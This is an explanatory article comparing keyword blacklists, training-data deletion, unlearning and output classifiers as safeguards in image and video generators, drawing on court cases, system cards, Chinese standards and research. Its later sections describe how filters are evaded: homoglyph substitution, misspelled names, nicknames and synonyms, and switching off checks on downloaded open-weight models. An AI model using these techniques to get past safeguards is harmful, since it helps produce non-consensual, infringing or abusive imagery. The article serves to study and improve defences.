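# Keyword blacklists and training-data deletion in generative AI: how they are bypassed, what they cost, and how output filters compare

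## Where a generative model can be filtered

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or video in response to a written request, called a prompt. Its developer trains it on a large collection of examples instead of writing out rules for its behaviour. During training, software adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters, until the output resembles the examples. Much of this material usually comes from the open internet, so the finished model can produce things its developer does not want to supply, such as sexual images of real people, help with weapons, or characters that belong to a film studio.

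Developers try to prevent unwanted output by refusing prompts that contain forbidden words, deleting material from the training data, or inspecting the model's output before the user sees it. How well each method works is in dispute, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing at which stage each one applies.

### One request, from training data to picture

An otherwise harmless request, such as a superhero picture for a birthday card, can produce an image that infringes copyright. Tsuburaya Productions owns the Japanese superhero Ultraman, and a Shanghai company holds the exclusive Chinese licence. That company sued the operator of Tab, a website that generated pictures from prompts, and on 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found the operator liable for copyright infringement. According to *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, the law firm KWM's account of the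 judgment, typing Ultraman's name was enough to get his likeness, and adding "with long hair" produced him with long hair.

The developer of an image model collects pictures with captions, and in a large collection some of them will show Ultraman. Finding and removing those pictures before training is called training-data deletion. The remaining pictures and captions shape the model's weights, and with them the links between words in captions and shapes in pictures. When a user later types a prompt, an input filter can check it before the model acts on it. If the prompt passes, the model generates a picture. Most recent image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. An output filter can then check the finished picture and withhold it.

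Tab's operator had put a keyword filter on prompts. It helped to some extent, but at the time of the trial other words related to Ultraman still produced pictures of him, and the court ordered the operator to do more. Mondaq's *An AI Company Generated Ultraman Pictures Were Found Liable of Copyright Infringement* reports that the court required the operator to prevent normal use of Ultraman-related prompts from producing substantially similar pictures, a much narrower standard than a guarantee against every possible prompt. The plaintiff had also asked for the Ultraman material to be deleted from the training data. The court refused because the operator had not trained the model; it had connected its website to another firm's. A website operator can check prompts and pictures, but only whoever trains the model can choose its training data.

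Disney and Universal identified similar places to filter when they sued the image service Midjourney in 2025. According to IPWatchdog's *Disney and Universal Become Latest to Sue Midjourney Over Generative AI Service* (2025), the complaint alleges that Midjourney could have controlled its training data, controlled its users' prompts, or used "technological protection measures", and chose not to. The European Audiovisual Observatory adds that the studios base a fallback claim, secondary liability, on the company's alleged ability to do the first two. The case shows that lawyers as well as engineers now argue about which stage a company should have filtered.

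Large developers tend to filter at every stage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document from September 2026, describes classifiers that screen the training data. It also describes two filters on the input: a language model checks a request against policy before it reaches the image generator, and then a monitor reads all text and images, including any the user uploads. The same monitor checks the finished image before the user sees it. Video has more output to inspect, and OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card lists checks on frames and on transcripts of the audio.

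### How a prompt becomes numbers

A word list filter compares the letters in each entry with the letters in the prompt, using one of two methods. Substring matching finds the entry anywhere in the prompt, even inside a longer word, so the entry "mario" also blocks a request for a marionette. Whole-word matching requires the entry to stand alone, so it allows "marionette", but the entry "murder" then misses "murdered".

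An image model processes a prompt as numbers rather than letters. A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. These numbers are only labels, so tokens with adjacent numbers are not necessarily related. The text encoder, a trained neural network, then turns each label into a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers, and adjusts it based on the other vectors in the prompt. For example, "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". The diffusion model receives these vectors, called embeddings, and uses them to guide how it removes noise at each step.

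Training decides where the embeddings lie, and it tends to put expressions with related uses close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

sim(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A character's name and a good description of the character may share no word at all and still have similar embeddings.

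In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether image models would generate fifty well-known characters without being given their names. The open model Playground v2.5 produced about 60% of the characters recognisably when given their names, and about 48% when given descriptions of around sixty words that left the names out. Another model, GPT-4V, judged whether the characters were recognisable with 82.5% accuracy, so these figures are approximate, and image models have changed a lot since. The researchers also compared ways of ranking single keywords by how well they called up a character, including closeness in the text encoder. The most effective was to count how often a word appeared with the character's name in LAION, a large public collection of captioned images. This suggests that the model learned from captions to associate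 certain words with a character, and a blacklist containing only the character's name doesn't block those words.

Nothing forces an input filter to work on spelling, however. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, kept the idea of a list but moved the comparison into the embeddings. Their system computes a vector *h*<sub>c</sub> for every forbidden concept *c* and a matching vector *h*<sub>p,c</sub> for the prompt, using a small trained layer that gives weight to the tokens relevant to that concept. In "a man gets murdered", checked against "murder", the last word should count for nearly everything. The prompt passes only if

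*D*(*h*<sub>c</sub>, *h*<sub>p,c</sub>) ≥ γ for every *c* on the list,

where *D* is the cosine distance (one minus the similarity) and γ is a threshold that the operator chooses. The operator can add a new concept without retraining anything, as with an ordinary word list. The price is that a match is no longer a plain yes or no, and someone has to pick γ.

Some services change the prompt instead of refusing it. OpenAI's DALL·E used a language model to rewrite each request, partly to avoid protected characters. When He and colleagues imitated this step with a one-word request for Mario, the rewritten prompt omitted his name but still described most of his costume.

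Homoglyphs and homographs can both cause errors in a keyword blacklist. A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code, such as Latin B and Cyrillic В. If the blacklist entry uses the Latin letter, a name typed with the Cyrillic one gets through unless the software first converts such variants to a standard form, a step known as normalisation. A homograph is a word spelled like another but with a different meaning. Link and Hulk, both among the fifty characters in the experiment, are also ordinary English words, so a blacklist that includes them can block text unrelated to the characters. Security writers blur the distinction by also using "homograph" for a whole string that looks like another because of homoglyphs.

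### Counting a filter's errors

Most filters that do more than match spellings are classifiers, which are trained models that score a text or an image for a category such as "unsafe". The operator sets a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. A classifier can be used at any of the three stages. At each, it can let through an unwanted item, which is called a miss (or false negative), or block a harmless one, which is called a false alarm (or false positive).

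OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), on the company's first public video generator, has a set of real counts. OpenAI wanted to reject uploaded pictures of realistic children while allowing adults and cartoon children, and it tested its classifier on just under 5,000 images. Adding up the rows for everything that should have passed gives this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child (should be flagged) | 1,555 caught | 34 misses | 1,589 |
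| Anything else (should pass) | 366 false alarms | 3,019 rightly passed | 3,385 |
| Total | 1,921 | 3,053 | 4,974 |

The detection rate, also known as recall or the true positive rate, is the share of unwanted items that the filter catches, here 1,555 of 1,589, or 97.9%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact unwanted, here 1,555 of 1,921, or 81%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks, here 366 of 3,385, or 10.8%. Drawings and other fictitious images of children accounted for 323 of the 366 false alarms, and OpenAI's policy allows such images if they are not sexual.

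Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends heavily on what people submit. Almost a third of the test images showed realistic children. If only one upload in a hundred did, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 8%. Precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in daily use unless one knows what share of uploads show realistic children.

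For nudity, the same document gives an "accuracy" of 97.25% after the input checks and 97.59% after the output checks. This figure is actually a detection rate, the share of about 200 violating samples that the moderation stopped. It doesn't include harmless requests, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100%.

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more unwanted material but also blocks more harmless material. Adding an entry to a word list has much the same effect. Deletion involves the same trade-off, because someone has to decide which of several million or billion items to remove, usually with a classifier or a word list. Mistakes at this stage leave some unwanted pictures in the training data and remove some harmless ones.

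### Deletion, unlearning and concept erasure

There is more than one way to remove something from a model. Deletion in the strict sense means taking examples out of the training data before training, so the weights never adjust to them. If the model already exists, its developer also has to train it again, which is very expensive for a large model. If the Guangzhou court had ordered someone to delete Ultraman from a training set, the existing model would have kept generating images of him until its developer trained a replacement.

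Machine unlearning changes a finished model's weights so that it loses a particular ability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists abilities related to biological threats and the generation of photorealistic nude images as targets. In image models, this is called concept erasure. An engineer alters the diffusion model or, in some methods, as Liu and colleagues note, the text encoder, so that a prompt for Ultraman, for example, produces some other figure.

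Unlearning and erasure are much cheaper than retraining, and a developer can apply them after discovering a problem. But the model has already learned the unwanted material, and the adjustment may hide that knowledge without removing it. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have so far found it hard to make unlearning robust. Deleting the material from the training data avoids the problem of hidden knowledge, but a model may still assemble the unwanted result from parts it learned elsewhere. Evidence that one approach fails is therefore not evidence against the other.

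### Open and closed weights

With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights and users reach the model through the developer's service. The service checks every prompt and every output, and the developer can tighten those checks quickly. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run a private copy. Bengio and colleagues describe several levels of access between the two. Midjourney v7 is available only through its own application, while programmers can send requests to Claude 4 from their own software. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5, which means training it further on a small set of their own examples, without giving them the weights. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 can be downloaded.

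Once the weights are public, prompt and output checks become optional. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) states that control mechanisms "cannot constrain model inputs and outputs" when users have direct access. For example, the widely used diffusers library includes a classifier that checks generated images for sexual content, but anyone running the library on their own computer can turn it off. Safeguards built into the weights last somewhat longer, but users can still undo them by fine-tuning, sometimes accidentally, with data that look benign. The developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a fix.

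Training-data deletion, unlike an output check, leaves users nothing to switch off. A user who wants what the model never learned has to find the missing material and train the model on it. That may take little work for one cartoon hero and much more for a field of science, but either is harder than skipping an output check. For open-weight developers, training data is therefore the only stage where a filter can keep working after release.

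Few developers report filtering their training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed developers' documentation and found paragraph-length descriptions of data filtering for only three models: gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4. Some of these descriptions concerned later training stages rather than the initial data. Among image and video generators, only the reports on FLUX and Wan2.x mentioned choosing data with safety in mind. Developers may have filtered data without reporting it, but without documentation, outsiders cannot tell whether a model never learned something or learned it but does not output it.

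## The case for word lists, for deletion and for output checks

Few developers document how they filter their training data, but eleven AI companies have publicly promised to remove child sexual abuse material from it. Chinese standards also call for a library of 10,000 or more keywords. OpenAI checked both the prompts and the finished videos in its Sora app. Large developers combine these methods, so people who favour one rarely want to abolish the others. They disagree about which one a developer can rely on when the rest fail.

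### Word lists

The case for word lists is mostly practical. Checking a prompt against a list takes almost no computing power, because a standard search algorithm (Aho–Corasick, from 1975) finds every entry in a single pass through the text. A list of ten thousand phrases takes hardly longer to check than a list of ten. A classifier runs a neural network on every prompt, which takes more computing power and makes users wait longer.

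The operator can also change a list within minutes. If a newspaper reports that an image website is generating an unlicensed character, an employee can add the character's name to the list, and the filter will block the next prompt that contains it. Removing the character from the training data would require searching millions of pictures and training the model again.

Another advantage of a word list is that anyone can read it. When it blocks a harmless prompt, the operator can find the entry responsible and remove or narrow it. A classifier gives only a score, and the operator can't tell by reading its millions of weights why one prompt scored 0.7 and another 0.4. Lists also appeal to regulators because an inspector can count the entries and see when the company last updated them.

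China has written word lists into its official standards. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003, which tells companies how to assess a generative AI service when they file it with the authorities. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed with a full national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The two documents contain the same main figures but differ in force.

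| Provision | Figure | Status in 2024 | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the keyword library | at least 10,000, updated weekly | recommended | reference appendix |
| Unlawful material in any one data source | at most 5% | required | required |
| Training data that passes a manual check of 4,000 items or more | at least 96% | required | reference appendix |
| Training data that passes an automated check of a tenth or more of the data | at least 98% | required | reference appendix |
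| Sampled output free of the listed risks | at least 90% | required | required |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | at least 95% | required | reference appendix |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | at most 5% | required | reference appendix |

The figure of 10,000 keywords is among the least binding of these. In 2024 it was a recommendation, worded as "should", and TC260 stated that missing such a recommendation would not affect a company's overall result. In 2025 it moved to an appendix of assessment methods, which is labelled "for reference". The keyword library has to cover 17 of the 31 listed risks. Eight of them, such as separatism, terrorism and pornography, should get at least 200 keywords each, and nine categories of discrimination at least 100 each. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the company decides how to use the other 7,500. Classifiers have to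 cover all 31 risks, including copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. This division makes sense, because nobody can list in advance the words that a breach of privacy will contain.

Under both documents, companies can use keywords to screen training data and test samples of output, as well as to check prompts. When a model runs on the user's own device, the 2025 standard requires generated content to be checked with "technologies such as keyword libraries", and the library to be updated regularly when the device is online. A word list suits a phone well because ten thousand short phrases take up a few hundred kilobytes.

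The refusal quotas limit both misses and false alarms. A tester draws at least 300 questions from each of two banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The model may get no more than 15 out of 300 wrong in either bank. The second bank must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. A company therefore can't pass by refusing everything sensitive, and a crude word list would probably block many of these questions.

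However, the company writes both question banks itself, so a pass partly reflects which questions it chose. The quotas also apply to the whole service, so a company could meet them with a mediocre list and a good classifier. A pass is therefore weak evidence of the list's quality. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translations, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures in the 2025 standard are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

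A user whose innocent prompts keep matching a badly chosen keyword could lose access to the service, as well as having those prompts refused. TC260 told companies to take measures such as suspending users who entered unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard keeps this penalty and lets each company set and announce its own limits.

The limits on training data allow some unwanted content to remain. A company must sample each source, such as a website, before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is unlawful or harmful. It then filters everything it has kept. At the final manual check, 96% of the sample must be clean, so a collection of ten million documents could pass with roughly 400,000 that should have been removed. This cleaning may well make a model's ordinary output milder, but preventing a model from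 ever learning a subject requires a far stricter limit.

### Training-data deletion

A word list or an output filter leaves the model able to produce unwanted content, so a user who gets past it can use that ability in full. Supporters of deletion want the model to lack that ability in the first place, because even a clever prompt cannot easily draw out what a model never learned. If the developer later publishes the weights, every copy will lack it too.

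Researchers have had trouble making machine unlearning robust. This helps the case for deleting training data, though it does not prove that deletion works. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes the trouble but makes no specific policy recommendations.

The most detailed programme for deleting training data is in child protection. The child-safety non-profit Thorn wrote *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) with All Tech Is Human, another non-profit, and several AI companies. Its first three recommendations for developers concern training data. The first is to avoid sources with a known risk of containing abuse material. The second is to scan the data they collect, using classifiers and hash matching (which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images), then remove any abuse material they find and report it where the law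 applies. The third is to keep pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content.

That last step concerns lawful pictures because a model can combine concepts it learned separately, an ability called composition. A model that has learned what children and adult sexual content look like may be able to put the two together, even if its training data contained no abuse material. Thorn recommends this separation to developers of open-source models but not to developers of closed models, perhaps because closed-model developers can still inspect each picture before a user sees it.

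Thorn gives all three steps the higher of its two grades for expected impact. It expects them to make a model harder to misuse, both directly and after fine-tuning, and less likely to produce abuse material from an innocent prompt. Removing known abuse images before training also means the model can't reproduce those images of particular victims from memory, a benefit no prompt filter can match. The grades are expert estimates, and Thorn gives no measurements with them.

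According to Thorn (2024), ten companies signed up to its principles in April of that year: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke joined in July. The companies committed to the general principles, but the detailed recommendations are optional. The principle on abuse material is to detect, remove and report it. The companies promised only to "address the risk" of having depictions of children and adult sexual content in the same training data, which leaves them free to choose how. They also agreed to publish their progress, and Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to a transparency report every year from 2025.

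In October 2025, Thorn's first annual update, *Safety by Design* (2025), reported that leading AI companies had filtered several training datasets for abuse material. The companies supplied this information, and Thorn did not verify it. Some of the update's lessons complicate the case for deletion. Ordinary filters for adult content can miss abuse material, so developers need specialised tools and expert reviewers. Removing abuse material from the training data also "isn't enough", because composition remains a risk, and more companies need a plan for it.

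Thorn therefore treats deletion as one layer among several. It wants companies to apply the same safeguards to open-weight models as to closed ones, such as data cleaning, user reporting and documented misuse testing. Of these, only data cleaning changes the weights that users download. A December 2025 protocol that Thorn (2025) wrote with the UK AI Security Institute covers stages from model training to content hosting and moderation.

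European regulation has taken up part of this programme. Thorn contributed to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the AI Act, and says its input helped secure two provisions. Companies have to document how they remove child sexual abuse material from training data, and they have to treat such material as a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. As Thorn describes it, the first provision requires companies to explain a process, unlike the Chinese standards, which set percentages.

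The same reasoning applies to text as well as pictures. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested it by deleting hazardous biological knowledge from language models' training data.

### What "gold standard" means

Deletion also has a reputation as the "gold standard" for making a model forget. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers often use this phrase for retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted data. Much of the paper explains why it keeps the phrase in quotation marks.

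They accept that retraining offers a guarantee. If a developer retrains a model without any pages from a certain website, those pages cannot have influenced the new weights. Methods that approximate retraining by adjusting a finished model usually offer only a probabilistic guarantee, and most of them are hard to apply to generative models.

But the guarantee covers only particular examples, and developers usually want to remove a whole concept. Bogen and colleagues note that a model trained on many other phone numbers may still generate one that was deleted. Likewise, a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man, and the model might still draw a very similar figure by generalising from the remaining pictures. Deletion may make such outputs less likely, but it can't guarantee that they won't occur.

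A wider deletion would be safer but would also remove more unrelated material. To be certain of removing Spider-Man, a developer might have to delete comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. Photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes at Halloween fall between the two extremes, and no technical rule settles whether to delete them. Two developers could therefore delete quite different sets of pictures and both claim to have met the gold standard.

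A narrow deletion can leave a famous character in the training data. Bogen and colleagues found that CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, could still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him, but it did contain people's own photographs, for example from Disney World. This is good evidence that copies of a famous character turn up in unexpected places. It is much weaker evidence about a model trained on no pictures of the character, because Mickey Mouse appeared in CommonCanvas's training photographs often enough for the model to learn him.

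Users can also reintroduce information that a developer has deleted. If a developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of many similar people, a user who types in that person's age, address and other details may still get a good guess at the person's health from patterns in the remaining records. Researchers call this "ununlearning". Deletion therefore works only if the missing material is also hard for users to supply themselves.

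Retraining also discards all the earlier training, and under privacy law thousands of people might each ask for their data to be removed. A developer could handle many requests in one training run, but would still have to retrain from time to time. Deletion is much cheaper before a model's first training run, which is the case Thorn's recommendations mainly address.

### Output checks

An output filter checks what the model produced, regardless of how the user worded the prompt. On Tab, the Ultraman website, typing "Ultraman" or a related word could produce the same picture. A word list has to cover both prompts to block it, whereas a classifier that recognises Ultraman needs only the picture.

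Courts often focus on outputs too. The Guangzhou court ordered Tab's operator to prevent substantially similar pictures, and American copyright courts also compare the new work with the old one. An output filter checks the material that might infringe. Privacy law also has a precedent. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on requests to remove personal information from Google's search results. According to Bogen and colleagues, Google had to keep the information out of results shown in the relevant countries but did not necessarily have to delete it from its underlying storage.

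An output filter also works on concepts that nobody can trace to particular training examples. If a model has pieced together a character's appearance from thousands of pictures, there may be no manageable set to delete, but the filter can still recognise the character in the output. Bogen and colleagues accept that methods aimed at output apply to such knowledge, with varying success, and usually need less computing power than retraining. The developer can also loosen an output filter later by changing its threshold, without the further training needed to restore deleted knowledge.

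Companies that check output also check prompts, as OpenAI did in its Sora video app, which it withdrew in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), automated systems scanned finished videos again in the app's public feed, and human reviewers focused on the most harmful kinds. OpenAI set stricter rules for video than for still images because video is more realistic and adds movement and sound. It conceded that "perfect protections are difficult" for audio. OpenAI gave no figures showing which check stopped more.

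An output filter has to recognise whatever it blocks. If a company removes Spider-Man from its image model and adds a filter to catch any remaining likeness, it will probably have to train the filter on pictures of Spider-Man, so the system as a whole will still contain information about him. This is a more serious problem with personal data. To stop a model from revealing someone's phone number, the operator may have to keep the number on file, even if that person asked for it to be deleted.

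Similarity is hard to define as well. Bogen and colleagues point out that no formula lets a computer determine when two works are "substantially similar" in the legal sense. A filter that catches copies of one picture of Mickey Mouse may miss copies of another. A broader filter will start to block parodies, which the law may allow, and superheroes in colours similar to a protected character's. Fair use can also depend on what the user will do with the picture, which a filter normally cannot detect.

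### Whether any outside filter can be enough

Some critics conclude that no filter outside the model can ever be enough, whether it checks the prompt or the output. They argue in part that a filter inspects a text or a picture, but the harm often comes from what someone does with it later. For example, a scammer could send the same polite email asking a customer to pay an invoice that a legitimate business sends routinely.

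Bogen and colleagues come close to this view when they call suppression methods "necessarily imperfect". They compare generative AI to the personal computer, which people can use to commit fraud or write a Broadway musical. To prevent every harmful use, a developer would have to foresee what people will do with the output in an unlimited number of situations. Some theorists have gone further and proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter can catch every harmful prompt.

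Bogen and colleagues' argument applies to safeguards inside the model as well as outside it. They do not propose the usual remedy, which is to build a model that can judge and decline requests itself. They count further training of a finished model among the suppression methods, which they consider imperfect, and in their account a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) does no better. A critic who trusts the model's own judgement more than a filter therefore needs a reason other than the imperfection of filters.

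Hardly anyone disputes that every filter makes mistakes. The Chinese quotas allow for misses, and OpenAI doesn't promise perfection. Bogen and colleagues suggest a more useful test for privacy law. They say courts and regulators would probably ask whether a company made a reasonable effort, and judge this by how hard it remains to extract the information. By that test, a filter with known gaps can still be worth having.

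### Four questions in dispute

Defenders of word lists accept some gaps if a list stops most ordinary requests for unwanted content and seldom blocks harmless ones. Critics expect that a model that can process paraphrases, foreign languages and descriptions will always respond to more wordings than anyone can list. Choosing between these views requires knowing how many unwanted prompts a list misses and how many harmless ones it blocks.

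Whether deleting training examples removes an ability depends largely on what else the model could learn it from. The parts of a cartoon hero in a red and blue suit appear all over the internet, while a laboratory technique may appear only in a few hundred specialist papers. Deletion could therefore fail for the hero and succeed for the technique.

Even a deletion that works may remove harmless knowledge too. Bogen and colleagues warn that removing one set of facts can change a model's answers about seemingly unrelated ones, and that developers cannot always predict these effects. If deletion damages only the subject in question, a developer can delete generously and accept some false alarms, but wrongly deleted documents matter much more if the damage spreads.

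A fair test of whether output checks do better than the alternatives would give each filter the same requests and set each to block the same share of harmless ones, because any filter can catch more by refusing more. It would also have to specify who runs the model, because users can switch off an output filter on a downloaded copy.

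## What word lists miss

A word list matches spellings, but the model behind it responds to what its training associated with those spellings. How much the list misses depends on the gap between the spellings and those associations.

For one unwanted concept, let *F* be the set of prompts that the list matches, and *M* the set of prompts from which the model produces the concept. If the concept is Ultraman and the list contains only his name, *F* consists of every prompt with the name in it, and *M* of every prompt that gets a recognisable picture of him. The list rightly blocks prompts that belong to both sets. A prompt in *F* but not in *M* is a false alarm. The evasions are the prompts in *M* but not in *F*, or

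*E* = *M* \ *F*.

Rewording a prompt defeats a blacklist only if the list misses the new wording and the model still generates the blocked content. Gibberish would pass the list, for example, but it probably wouldn't produce a picture of Ultraman.

*M* has no sharp boundary, because a diffusion model starts from random noise and the same prompt can produce Ultraman on one run and a different character on the next. Users can also try again. If a prompt works with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A prompt that works 30% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, and a 97% chance in ten.

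Counting the evasions is pointless, since adding a harmless word to any of them makes another. The operator needs to know how often people send them:

miss rate = P(prompt not in *F* | prompt in *M*),

where the probability is over the prompts that users actually type. The same list can have a low miss rate among people who type a character's name and a high one among people whose last prompt it refused. Published tests of word lists disagree widely, mostly because they use different mixtures of prompts.

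An operator can close the gap by enlarging *F*, so the list matches more wordings, or by shrinking *M*, so fewer wordings produce the concept. Which fix works depends on how the user changed the prompt.

### Look-alike characters

Unless the software normalises the text first, one Cyrillic letter is enough to take a name out of *F*.

Replacing a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet can get a banned name past a word list, but it may also stop the model from recognizing the name. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's DALL·E 2 for Big Ben in the rain, with a Cyrillic В in place of the B in "Ben". The model drew rainy places, but no picture contained the tower or anything like it. Greek letters in "New York" and an Arabic one in "Great Wall" had the same effect. The researchers said they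 could hide any object they tried in this way, although they had to alter each word of names with several words. They were worried about sabotage, such as a browser extension that secretly alters people's prompts to make an image service look useless.

This probably happens because a foreign letter makes the tokenizer split a familiar name into fragments that rarely appeared together in the text encoder's training data.

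When Struppek and colleagues asked DALL·E 2 for a photo of an actress and replaced the "o" in a less important word, "of", with a Korean look-alike, it still drew actresses, but with stereotypically Korean features. The researchers traced this to CLIP, the text encoder used in DALL·E 2 and early versions of Stable Diffusion. CLIP places characters from the same script close together and near words for the associated culture. Look-alikes disrupted prompts most when they appeared in the words that named the subject, which are also the words a list would contain.

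These are examples from 2022, not measured rates, and a newer model may handle odd spellings better. Operators should still fix the list, which takes little work. Ordinary normalisation in Unicode, the international standard for text, merges variants of the same letter, such as the full-width Latin letters found in East Asian text, but it keeps Latin B and Cyrillic В apart because they are different letters. The Unicode Consortium also publishes a table of "confusables", which assigns a common stand-in to characters that look alike. The filter replaces every character in the prompt and the list entry with its stand-in and compares the results, called skeletons, so Cyrillic В matches Latin B.

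Skeletons also produce accidental matches. The table turns "m" into "rn", because they look alike in many fonts, so "modem" and "modern" have the same skeleton. Software should use skeletons only for comparison and pass the user's original text to the model.

Struppek and colleagues consider rejecting every prompt that contains non-Latin characters, or converting all such characters to Latin ones. They point out that people could then no longer name things from their own languages that have no Latin spelling. Flagging only words that mix Latin with Cyrillic or Greek letters would inconvenience fewer people, since few real words mix them.

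They also tried to repair the text encoder itself. They fine-tuned it for 500 steps so that prompts containing any of five look-alikes of "o" got nearly the same embeddings as prompts with the ordinary spelling. The cultural stereotypes almost disappeared, and image quality hardly changed. However, this repair could make a word list easier to bypass. If the encoder treats an altered name like the original, the prompt is back in *M* but still outside *F*, so a trick that used to fail starts to work. An operator who makes an encoder more tolerant of look-alikes should therefore also normalise the text before checking it against the list.

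### Misspellings

Misspelled names can fail in the same way. When He and colleagues gave Playground v2.5 the correct names of their fifty characters, it drew 33 recognisably. When they replaced three random letters in each name, it drew one. They add that even minor misspellings generally did not produce the character.

Yet misspellings apparently worked in the best-known case of filter evasion. In 2024 a fake nude image of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. The news site 404 Media traced it to Microsoft's image generator, Designer, and found that users had misspelled her name or used her nicknames, and had described sexual acts without explicit words. The case shows that some altered names got past Designer's filter and still produced her likeness, but it does not prove that the filter relied on a word list, because Microsoft had not disclosed how it worked.

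The two findings are compatible. Three random letters make up most of a name like Elsa or Link, whereas people tend to misspell a singer's name in a few common ways, which a model could have learned from captions on the internet. The rest of a prompt can also indicate who is meant. Some services also have a language model rewrite the prompt first, as DALL·E did. The instructions that He and colleagues extracted from DALL·E tell its language model to change requests for real people even if a name is misspelled, so OpenAI evidently expected it to recognise such names. If it recognises the name but doesn't follow the instruction, it might pass the correct spelling to the image generator.

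The usual way to catch misspellings is to measure edit distance, the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one word into another. A filter can block anything within one or two edits of an entry, but this also blocks some legitimate words. For a five-letter entry such as "mario", 281 strings of lower-case letters are exactly one edit away, and tens of thousands are within two. Most are gibberish, but they include the name "maria". Similarly, "hulk" is one edit from "bulk" and "hull". Fewer real words are close to long names, so an operator can set a higher edit limit for "spongebob" than for "link".

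Edit distance fails when the new wording is spelled very differently from the old. A nickname may share no letters with the name, and reversing the order of two words can count as a dozen edits.

### Synonyms and nicknames

The operator can add a celebrity's nicknames to the list, since usually only a few are in wide use. Listing all the words for violence is much harder, and many of them also have innocent uses. Matching on meaning is meant to solve this problem. Liu and colleagues compared it with a word list in their 2024 study of Latent Guard, the filter that compares embeddings.

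The CoPro dataset has 723 harmful concepts and 226,104 prompts. A language model wrote unsafe prompts around each concept, then wrote a safe version of each prompt by removing the harmful part and leaving the rest. For example, "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". For the synonym test, a language model replaced the concept in each unsafe prompt with another expression for it. The safe prompts stayed the same.

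The researchers trained Latent Guard on 578 of the concepts and held out the other 145. The word list needed no training. In each test, it contained all the concepts being tested and used substring matching. The table gives the share of prompts that each method classified correctly.

| Method | Training concepts, explicit wording | Training concepts, synonyms | Held-out concepts, explicit wording | Held-out concepts, synonyms |
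|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.805 | 0.549 | 0.895 | 0.482 |
| CLIPScore (plain embeddings) | 0.628 | 0.557 | 0.672 | 0.572 |
| BERTScore (plain embeddings) | 0.632 | 0.549 | 0.739 | 0.594 |
| Language model | 0.747 | 0.764 | 0.746 | 0.757 |
| Latent Guard | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.867 | 0.824 |

The word list did best of all on explicit wording for the held-out concepts, but its accuracy fell from 0.895 to 0.482 on synonyms. This drop understates how much detection it lost. Each test had equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, so accuracy is the average of the detection rate *d* and the share *s* of safe prompts that the filter rightly passes:

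accuracy = (*d* + *s*) / 2.

The list and the safe prompts were the same in both tests, so *s* was too, and it cancels out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other:

*d*<sub>explicit</sub> − *d*<sub>synonym</sub> = 2 × (0.895 − 0.482) = 0.826.

The list's detection rate therefore fell by about 83 percentage points. Because a detection rate must be between 0% and 100%, the list must have caught at least 83% of the explicit prompts and at most 17% of the synonyms. An accuracy below one half also means it blocked a larger share of the safe prompts than of the unsafe ones.

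For the 578 training concepts, the same calculation gives a loss of 51 points. Liu and colleagues explain that a synonym for one concept was sometimes another entry on the list, which presumably happens more often on a list four times as long. A longer list therefore catches more paraphrases, although its lower accuracy on explicit prompts suggests that it also blocked more safe prompts.

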